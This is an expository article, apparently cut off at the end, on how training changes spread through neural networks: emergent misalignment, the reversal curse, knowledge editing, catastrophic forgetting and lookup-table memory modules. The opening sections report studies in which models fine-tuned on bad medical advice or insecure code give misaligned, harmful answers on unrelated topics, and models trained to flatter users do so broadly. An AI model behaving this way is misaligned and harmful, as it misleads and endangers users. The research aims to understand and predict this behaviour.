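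Rates of misaligned answers vary widely and depend on how one measures them. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, and 4.5 percent of its answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues used were misaligned by this standard. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds of bad behaviour had increased.

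### Predicting how far the change reaches

If emergent misalignment is a form of spillover, it should be strongest for questions that the model represents similarly to the training data. To test this, Li and colleagues took 822 questions from real users and measured, before fine-tuning, how far the model's representation of each question was from its average representation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for harmfulness. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

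The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how predictable a single answer is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The distance also did not predict how the answers changed when the researchers added random tokens to a question or paraphrased it.

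The format of the training data mattered as well. Li and colleagues rewrote some of the datasets, turning bad advice into code with the same content and insecure code into advice. Misalignment was on average 52.5 percent lower with the code format. Most of the test questions resemble requests for advice, so this result would be expected if similarity to the training data controls how far misalignment spreads.

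Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models behave badly inside and outside the subject area of their training. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on other subjects, such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates approximately followed the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

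Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates of unsafe answers inside and outside the training subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families fell near the same line, with some exceptions. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's results from the lines fitted to the others, the predictions explained a median of 67 percent of the variation.

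Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the number of weights in a LoRA addition mostly moved a model along the line. They reduced the unwanted spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour on the training subject too. Restricting which layers could change affected the slope $\beta$ itself. For spread from medicine to repairs, $\beta$ was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were.

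Suppose training raises the unsafe rate on medical questions from 50 to 84 percent, and the rate on repair questions starts at 16 percent. With a slope of 0.63, the repair rate rises to about 36 percent, and with a slope of 0.37, to about 26 percent. Freezing a layer removes its weights from the sum that makes up the tangent kernel, so the choice of which layers to train can change how strongly two subjects are linked. But this choice does not always limit how far a behaviour spreads. Models trained to flatter users did so about as often outside the training subjects as inside them, whichever layers the researchers trained.

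*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests where in a conversation the link arises. The researchers fine-tuned models to learn habits, such as mentioning goblins, under different system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). To locate a habit, they replaced a fine-tuned model's internal numbers at chosen tokens with those of the original model. When a habit appeared only under its own system prompt, replacing the numbers at the prompt's tokens removed much of it. When a habit had spread widely, the tokens that mattered were those that introduce the model's answer, which are identical in every conversation.

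### Why the general change can be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026, in work that Li and colleagues summarise, that when a model is trained only on bad medical advice, a general change in its behaviour is easier to produce than a change limited to medicine. The narrower change is still possible in principle.

A model with two weights shows one possible reason. Suppose its tendency to give harmful answers is $2w_g+w_m$ for medical questions and $2w_g$ for all others. The weight $w_g$ affects every answer and has a larger effect than $w_m$, as it might if earlier training had already given the model a strong feature for harmful behaviour. Both weights start at zero, and the model is trained towards a tendency of 1 on medical questions. The gradient is twice as large for $w_g$ as for $w_m$, so training ends at $w_g=0.4$ and $w_m=0.2$. The tendency is then 1 for medical questions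 and 0.8 for all others.

The purely medical solution, $w_g=0$ and $w_m=1$, fits the examples just as well, but the weights must move more than twice as far to reach it (a distance of 1 instead of 0.45). Training on medical questions alone doesn't push $w_g$ back down. If the data also included harmless answers to other questions, training would lower $w_g$ until only the medical tendency remained.

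It is still unclear how well this describes real models. Domingues and colleagues list several competing explanations, including a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains and fine-tuning strengthens. Li and colleagues doubt that such a persona explains everything. They found that the harmfulness of answers was consistently related to distance from the training data in fine-tuned models, but not in models told to act evil. They also extracted a direction linked to misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing it from the model trained on medical advice raised that model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent.

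The effect also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the extent of emergent misalignment varied when models from different points in pre-training were fine-tuned. The paper conjectures that the features supporting this kind of spread can suddenly break down and recover.

Small details of the data can also mislead. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the same model misaligned again and again.

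### Facts learned in one direction

Despite so much spillover, a model can learn a fact without learning its simplest consequences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some celebrities always appeared with the name first and others with the description first. The researchers paired names and descriptions at random, so a model could not have known the answers beforehand. When a model had been trained with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the name no higher a probability than random words.

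An associative memory shows how one update can spread too far and still miss the reversed fact. Suppose training stores the film's title as the value $v$ under the key $k$, which represents the context "Daphne Barrington is the director of". Adding the outer product $vk^\top$ changes the output for any other context, with key $k'$, by $v\,(k\cdot k')$, so the update can only strengthen or weaken the film's title in the output. Let the entries of each key stand for Daphne Barrington, Uriah Hawthorne (another invented celebrity) and the phrase "is the director of". The key for the training context is then (1, 0, 1), and the key for the same phrase after Hawthorne's name is (0, 1, 1). The dot product of the training key with itself is 2, and with Hawthorne's key it is 1. The update therefore pushes the film's title half as strongly for Hawthorne, who did not direct it.

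In the reversed context, "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", the right output is Barrington's name. However large the overlap is, this update can only push the title again. The matrix does contain enough information to recover the name's key, because its transpose gives

$$(vk^\top)^\top v=k\,(v\cdot v)$$

But a network computes its outputs with the matrix, not its transpose. The edit by Christensen and Smith showed a similar asymmetry. It suppressed golf after "Woods" but left Woods as the answer to a question about golf.

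A real model also learns to predict the name in the training sentence, but only at the beginning, before the description has appeared, so the sentence doesn't train it to produce the name after the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise attributes the failure partly to the training objective.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few items in a body of text are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order. Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once normally and once in reverse, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than ordinary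 models. This fits the explanation from the training objective, because the reversed text makes the model produce the name after the description.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It also notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a statement that follows from the original. "A cat is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a cat, so a model that reversed every statement would draw some false conclusions.

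### Edited facts and their consequences

A similar failure occurs when researchers change a fact that a model has already learned. Many knowledge-editing methods calculate a change to particular weights instead of training the model on new text. If an edit changes a person's nationality from American to British, the model's answer about the capital of that person's country should also change from Washington to London. The changes that should follow from an edit are called its ripple effects. Other facts, such as the person's date of birth, should stay the same.

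*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for both and found that prominent editing methods often change a fact without consistently changing the facts that follow from it. Models do worst on two-step questions, like the one about the capital, according to the summary in *RIPPLECOT* (2024). In tests with two-, three- and four-step questions, performance fell further as the number of steps grew.

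As with stiffness, a small update improves the answer to a related question only if the gradients of the two losses point in roughly the same direction. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examined how the success of ripple effects correlates with GradSim, a measure of gradient similarity. Two facts can be closely related logically and still have dissimilar gradients.

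### Facts that a model remembers but cannot use

Editing methods change weights in unusual ways, so their failures might not carry over to ordinary training. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whole fine-tuning runs on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training facts came from a biomedical and an academic database, and before training the models could answer only about 4 to 6 percent of the questions about these facts.

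In one biomedical example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. After training, the models recalled 97 to 100 percent of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of questions like this, which require combining two facts.

They did much better on another type of question, with 77 to 98 percent correct. One asked which protein carries two named drugs, after the model had learned the protein for each drug separately. This question shares its drug names and relation with the training questions, which both had that protein as their answer, so the overlap leads to the correct answer. In the chained question, the overlap leads from "embryo" to IGFBP3, which is only the intermediate step.

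The model must next use IGFBP3 as a key, and the order of its layers can prevent this. Suppose the association from IGFBP3 to mecasermin is stored in layer 12. If the association from embryo to IGFBP3 is in layer 6, the model can find the gene first and then the drug. If it is in layer 20, the gene appears only after the calculation has passed layer 12, and the model cannot go back. Either position works equally well for the simple training question, "Which gene is expressed in the embryo?", so the loss does not favour layer 6. Once the model reliably gives the right answer, the error term is close to zero and the weights almost stop changing.

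Dai and colleagues looked for such misplaced knowledge by copying a model's internal numbers for an entity, such as the embryo, from one layer into another while the model processed the same question. This adds no outside information. The table gives the results for three models on the biomedical questions. The column for written reasoning gives the results when the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step before answering.

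| Model | Facts recalled | Chained questions | With written reasoning | After copying numbers from an unrelated fact | After copying numbers between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the most effective layers. Trying many positions produces some right answers by luck, and even copying numbers from an unrelated fact helped a little. But copying the right entity's numbers helped much more, which is strong evidence that the models had stored usable information in the wrong place. The most effective copies went from early or late layers into the middle ones. Written reasoning may help for a related reason, since a model that writes down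 the gene's name can read it as input and start again from the first layer.

Dai and colleagues then built the correction into training by adding a loss term that pulls the entity's representation in a middle layer towards its representation in a later layer. They still trained the models only on the individual facts, and no longer needed to copy anything afterwards. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no harm to recall of the facts. Applying the same term to two late layers brought little or no improvement, as expected if the information is missing from the middle layers. But if the Qwen models started from the accuracy shown in the table, they would still fail to answer about four in five chained questions correctly, even if their accuracy doubled.

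## Forgetting, and networks given a real lookup table

The spillover from new training can change outputs that were already right. In the worst case, training on new material abruptly destroys most of what a network had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

### Ones and twos

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one, such as 1 + 9 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 additions that involve a two. After a single round of this training, the network could no longer answer the first set correctly, and its output was often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. Even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets, became much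 worse at first.

In another experiment, the network learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that gave each first word a new partner. People who had learned two such lists in an earlier study still remembered about half of the first. After a similar amount of training on the second list, the network gave almost no correct answers for the first. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these helped enough. The network learned both lists easily when they were mixed during training, so the failure came from the order of training and not from a lack of capacity.

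The three-weight network for "cat" and "dog" shows how this happens. Suppose the target is 1 for animals that purr and 0 for those that don't. Training on "cat" alone until its output is 1 gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Training on "dog" alone until its output is 0 then moves them to about (−0.05, 0.06, 0), which lowers the output for "cat" to 0.01. The loss during those steps covers only "dog", so no update corrects the output for "cat".

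Now suppose each step uses both words, at a moment when the output for "cat" is 0.5 too low and the output for "dog" 0.5 too high. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the two corrections are

$$0.5\,(1,\,1,\,0)-0.5\,(1,\,0.8,\,0)=(0,\,0.1,\,0)$$

The corrections to the first weight, which affects both words equally, cancel. This leaves a small correction to the second weight, the only one that affects the two words differently. Many such steps move the weights towards (−4, 5, 0), which gives the right output for both words. Interleaving therefore works by cancelling the changes that conflict between examples, and it is slow because the remaining changes are small.

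Developers shuffle the texts for pre-training, so old and new material is mixed from the start. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject brings forgetting back. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier examples into the new training. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that the amount of material to replay grows with everything the model learns, and that modern models go through many rounds of training, each with results that need protecting.

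### A fast memory beside a slow one

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this to explain why the brain has two learning systems. They took a network that had learned facts about birds and fish and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone was fast but damaged what the network knew about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the other animals did little damage but took much longer.

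An animal often has to remember something after a single experience, so slow learning alone is not enough. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain uses two learning systems. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus records each experience immediately, in patterns with few active cells and little overlap, and later replays it to the neocortex, mixed in with other memories. This fits the observation that damage to the hippocampus often erases recent memories but spares old ones.

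The need for little overlap comes from a trade-off between stability and transfer. A training step on "cat" moved the output for "dog" nine tenths as far, which helps if the two words need the same answer and does damage if they don't. A lookup table has no overlap, so training on one word neither helps nor damages another. Robert French placed lookup tables and ordinary networks at opposite ends of this trade-off in 1997. Training can reduce the conflict by making words overlap only where they agree, but learning where they agree again requires interleaved examples.

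Engineers can build a fast memory as a datastore, a searchable collection of items outside the network. In the nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), each item consists of the network's internal numbers for one training context and the token that came next. The model searches for the contexts closest to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them with the network's own prediction:

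$$P(w\mid c)=\lambda\,P_{\text{store}}(w\mid c)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{net}}(w\mid c)$$

Adding an item to the store changes no weights and no other items, but it can change the prediction for any context close to the new one. The network's shared weights determine which contexts are close, so the store generalises only through the way the network searches it. Other systems, such as REALM and RETRO, retrieve passages of text for the network to use. Their operators can add or remove a fact without training, but every answer requires a search. Lin and colleagues also doubt that retrieval suits skills such as coding, where it is hard to know what to look up.

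### A table inside the network

A datastore grows with the text it holds, so it can't show whether a fixed number of parameters is more useful as a table or as shared weights. Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University, allows that comparison. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built large tables of word sequences into a transformer and trained them together with the rest of the network. At each position in a text, the module works as follows:

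1. It treats tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23 percent.
2. It takes the n-grams that end at the current token, in the main experiments the last two tokens and the last three.
3. It turns each n-gram into row numbers with hash functions. A hash function is a fixed calculation that scrambles its input into a number within a given range. Engram has eight for each length of n-gram, each with its own table, so it retrieves 16 rows and joins them into one list, $e$.
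4. It compares this list with the network's internal numbers at that position, $h$, which already reflect the wider context. The result is a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
5. It adds the retrieved information to $h$, scaled by the gate.

In simplified form, the last two steps are

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,W_V e$$

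where norm rescales a list to a standard size, $d$ is the length of $h$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opened at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, which slowed the model's text generation by less than 3 percent.

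Engram is not quite a pure lookup table, partly because different n-grams can share a row. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model with this module, gives about 16 million rows for each table. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 99,092 different tokens after merging. These can form 9.8 billion pairs, or about 600 per row. Most of the pairs never occur, but many rows still serve several n-grams. Two pairs that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the other seven, so they usually have only an eighth of the numbers retrieved for pairs in common.

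The entries also pass through the same matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so training on one n-gram can change the effect of all the others. The gate depends on shared weights too, because the earlier layers compute $h$. As in a smoothed n-gram model, every context that ends in the same two tokens uses the same rows for those tokens.

### Equal parameters, equal computation

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without more computation per token. Cheng and colleagues asked what share of the parameters not used for a given token should go to a lookup table.

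Each model had 9.9 billion parameters, used 993 million of them per token, and did the same amount of computation per token. The models differed in how many experts were replaced with table rows. As the table's share of the spare parameters grew, the loss followed a U-shaped curve. It was 1.7248 with all the spare parameters in experts and reached a minimum of 1.7109 with about 20 percent in the table. This improvement of 0.0139 makes each correct token about 1.4 percent more probable on average. In smaller models with 5.7 billion parameters, the best share was between 20 and 25 percent.

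With roughly 60 percent of the spare parameters in the table, the loss was about the same as with none. Beyond that point, the loss is higher than it would be without the table. Cheng and colleagues explain that a model dominated by its table has too little capacity for computation that depends on context, and storing more phrases can't make up for it. However large the table's share of the spare parameters, it never replaces the whole network, because the attention blocks and the parameters used for each token remain.

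They then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from in each block, and the other had 55 experts and a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
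| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

The gains from adding a table of phrases are smallest on the two tests of factual recall, where one would expect them to be largest. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table replacing some of the early layers' computation. They cite an analysis of a model without a table, which needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, its internal numbers at the last word represented only Wales, the country. With a table, one lookup can supply much of this information, leaving more layers for other computation.

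Several measurements fit this account. Activations in layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it. In a smaller model, a single table helped most in layer 2 and less in deeper layers, where the network would already have done the table's work itself. The table also seemed to free attention for distant text. At equal pre-training loss, the model with a table scored 97.0 on finding several items hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2 for the model without one.

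Some of Engram's gains outside factual recall may come from easier access to the latest phrase rather than from stored content. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) added n-gram information to finished models without training or storing anything. Their module averages the ordinary embeddings of the last few tokens and adds the result to some of the layers, scaled by its similarity to what is already there. The average over ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all six language models, while the PopQA score rose by at most 0.3.

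The size of the advantage when other researchers train the models is also uncertain. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained their own models with and without Engram, at equal numbers of parameters. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score over nine tests was 52.43 with the table and 51.95 without it; at 0.92 billion, the averages were 45.03 and 45.62. The reversal at the smaller size comes entirely from a test of yes-or-no questions, on which models this small scored close to chance. On the other eight tests, the smaller model averages 44.8 with the table and 44.3 without it. The advantage is therefore fairly consistent but slight at these sizes.

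### Switching the table off

Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested what the table contributed to the trained 26.7-billion-parameter model by setting the table's output to zero. The model kept 81 to 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, but only 29 to 44 percent on factual tests. On TriviaQA it kept 29 percent, a score of about 15.

The model that never had a table scored 48.8 on the same test, so shared weights can hold nearly as many of these facts when there is no table. When a model is trained with a table, it comes to rely on the table for facts, and the shared weights no longer produce them alone. Some of the drop may also come from disruption, because the later layers never learned to work without the table. The reading comprehension scores suggest that this disruption was moderate.

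Several released models now contain such tables. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and an updated version in October, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports that the model has 763 billion parameters, 196 billion of them in n-gram tables. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite also use n-gram tables, and Google's Gemma models use a related technique.

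Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, wanted to compress the lookup tables of the DeepSeek, Qwen and LongCat models. For comparison, they tested each model with every lookup returning zero. The table below gives the scores with and without the lookups.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
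| Natural Questions (facts) | 43.2 → 30.4 | 42.4 → 37.6 | 26.2 → 10.4 |
| MMLU | 88.2 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

In the DeepSeek model, rare facts depend heavily on the table, school mathematics hardly depends on it, and programming is in between. Qwen keeps almost three quarters of its PopQA score without the table, so its shared weights can supply most of the rare facts it knows. LongCat loses nearly everything, including arithmetic, and its MMLU score is close to the 25 that guessing would give. *FactorEngram* (2026) notes that some designs add the retrieved rows to the input embeddings, before the first layer. Removing the table from such a design damages the input to the whole network. This may explain LongCat's losses, since it can't be doing arithmetic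 by looking up phrases.

The size of the drop also depends on the testing method. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA without its tables, compared with 23.3 in Han and colleagues' test. In both cases the model lost more than half its score. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

### Rare names and common phrases

Chen and colleagues also looked at which lookups matter. The gate mostly suppresses the most frequent n-grams, even though they account for so many lookups. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the pair of tokens ending in "The" uses rows that occurred about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, and the gate there was 0.035. At the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers", the rows had occurred at most 15 times, and the gates were between 0.20 and 0.26. When the researchers stored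 the tables with about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

The pattern held across 4,000 PopQA questions. Chen and colleagues estimated each lookup's importance from its gate, the size of its row and the matrix that processes it. For token pairs in the earlier of the model's two modules, rows that occurred more than a thousand times in the sample received 32 percent of the lookups but accounted for only 3.8 percent of the importance. Rows that never occurred in the sample received 14 percent of the lookups and accounted for 23 percent of the importance.

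This division resembles the one McClelland and colleagues proposed, in which a store with little overlap holds specific items and shared weights hold common patterns. The model was given a table and a gate, but the division itself wasn't imposed. The store still can't work without the shared weights. The gate for one row used by "a good" was much stronger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason", with a sum of squared gates 57 times as large. A table indexed only by "a good" can't distinguish the two phrases, so the rest of the network has to determine when the retrieved row is useful.

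Engram's successors have moved both towards and away from a pure table. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) gives the most frequent n-grams their own rows and leaves the others hashed. *FactorEngram* brings back sharing by building the table's entries from common factors. *Lngram* (2026) computes row numbers from the network's internal representations instead of the tokens. Differently worded phrases can then use the same row if the network represents them similarly, so the shared weights determine which inputs share an entry.

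### Writing to a few slots

Engram shows what a table contributes when it trains with the rest of the network. Lin and colleagues tested whether a trained model can learn new facts without forgetting old ones. They used a memory layer, which replaces one feed-forward block with a large pool of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query from the network's internal numbers, finds the keys that best match it, and adds up their values, giving better matches more weight. Unlike Engram's rows, the slots have no fixed connection to particular words.

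Lin and colleagues added a memory of one million slots to the twelfth of 22 layers in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each token, four parallel searches selected 32 slots each. They found that training only the slots that a new fact uses doesn't solve the problem of forgetting. Some slots help with grammar or general knowledge in all kinds of text, so changing them damages predictions everywhere.

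They therefore ranked the slots by a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which favours words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot $i$, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, which consist of ordinary pre-training text, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. They used 1,000 background batches. A slot that appears in all of them scores zero, because $\log(1001/1001)=0$, however often the new fact uses it. For a slot that appears in nine of them, the logarithm is 4.6. At each step, training changed only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and left everything else alone.

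The model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, with each batch containing different wordings of a single fact. Lin and colleagues then measured how much its score had fallen on Natural Questions, a test of other facts.

| Method | Fall in Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. LoRA also trains few parameters, but the ones it adds are used for every token. How much a network forgets depends less on how many weights change than on how many other inputs depend on those weights.

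In this comparison, Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and a version of Adam for the other two. When they used the same version of Adam for all three, the sparse method still forgot less, although Adam's momentum is poorly suited to a table. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning either learned little or forgot nearly everything. In one run, it raised the score on the new facts from 0.36 to 0.65, while the score on Natural Questions fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

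One fact typically occupies 100 to 500 slots, counting those used by every wording of the fact and by the question about it. Changing far fewer is often enough. For the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, all the wordings had 169 slots in common, but training 25 was enough to get the right answer. Sparse memory fine-tuning is stable because it stores new information in the table's slots, but it relies on the shared weights for transfer. These weights are frozen, and they lead a question the model hasn't trained on to the same slots as the statements, so the model can answer it. They learned to do this during pre-training, from interleaved text.

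A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to already trained models. It also reports fast learning with little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. The best balance between learning and preservation varied with the task. Both papers mainly test whether a model can answer factual questions. Lin and colleagues name coding and reasoning as the next step. A small set of slots may not be enough for those, because improving a general skill requires changing the outputs for a great many inputs.

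## Why training tends to find shared solutions

With enough weights, an ordinary network can fit each training example separately, as a lookup table would, or learn a rule that covers many of them. Either solution can bring the training loss to zero, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training so often ends with something closer to the rule.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks find shared solutions because they lack the capacity to memorise. They trained several networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, which fall into ten classes, using the true labels. Then they gave every photograph a random label, so that a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table shows the share of labels each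 network got right. The last two networks are fully connected.

| Network | Weights | New images, after true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

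The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels. Networks could also learn labels for images of pure noise.

The labels take up little space. Each random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight in the Inception network. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels for $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The counting argument that rules out a complete lookup table in a language model therefore does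 not apply to these networks.

The usual precautions against memorisation, known as regularisation, also cannot explain the good results on true labels. Two examples are weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and training on randomly cropped copies of the images. The Inception network classified 89.05 percent of new images correctly with both and 85.75 percent with neither.

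Classical learning theory expects good generalisation from a learner that can express only simple patterns. These networks can express almost any labelling and generalise anyway, a puzzle that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes. The same network and training method memorise one set of labels and generalise from another, so the explanation has to involve the data and how training responds to them.

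### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real and random data. They trained a network for a single pass through a set of handwritten digits, and repeated this from 100 different random starts. The network classified many digits correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the digits with noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would produce. A network filling in a lookup table should learn every entry about equally easily, so the consistent differences among the real digits are some evidence that the network wasn't just filling in a table.

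The order of learning was clearest when part of the data was corrupt. With random labels on 20 to 80 percent of the training images, accuracy on clean test images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then declined as it fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also estimated the complexity of what the network had learned by measuring the share of images for which a very small change to the image could change the prediction. This share rose sharply as the network went from learning real patterns to fitting the noise.

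Networks took longer to reach perfect accuracy when they had more training examples, but the increase was much larger for noise than for real data. A lookup table takes longer to fill when it has more entries, whereas further examples of a pattern are partly redundant. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, considerably slowed the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones.

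Even with random labels, training does more than fill in a lookup table, because the images still have edges and textures in common. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help a network learn a later task on different images. Under other conditions it hinders that learning, because the network's later layers have become too specialised.

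The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* uses gradients to explain why networks learn patterns before they memorise individual examples. Early in training, the gradients of corrupt examples are inconsistent and partly cancel, while those of normal examples in the same class agree. Ren's misleadingly labelled examples fit this explanation, since their neighbours at first pulled the prediction towards the right answer.

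### One shared direction and a hundred private ones

The arithmetic behind this explanation is short. Suppose the loss on example $i$ has the gradient

$$g_i=s+e_i$$

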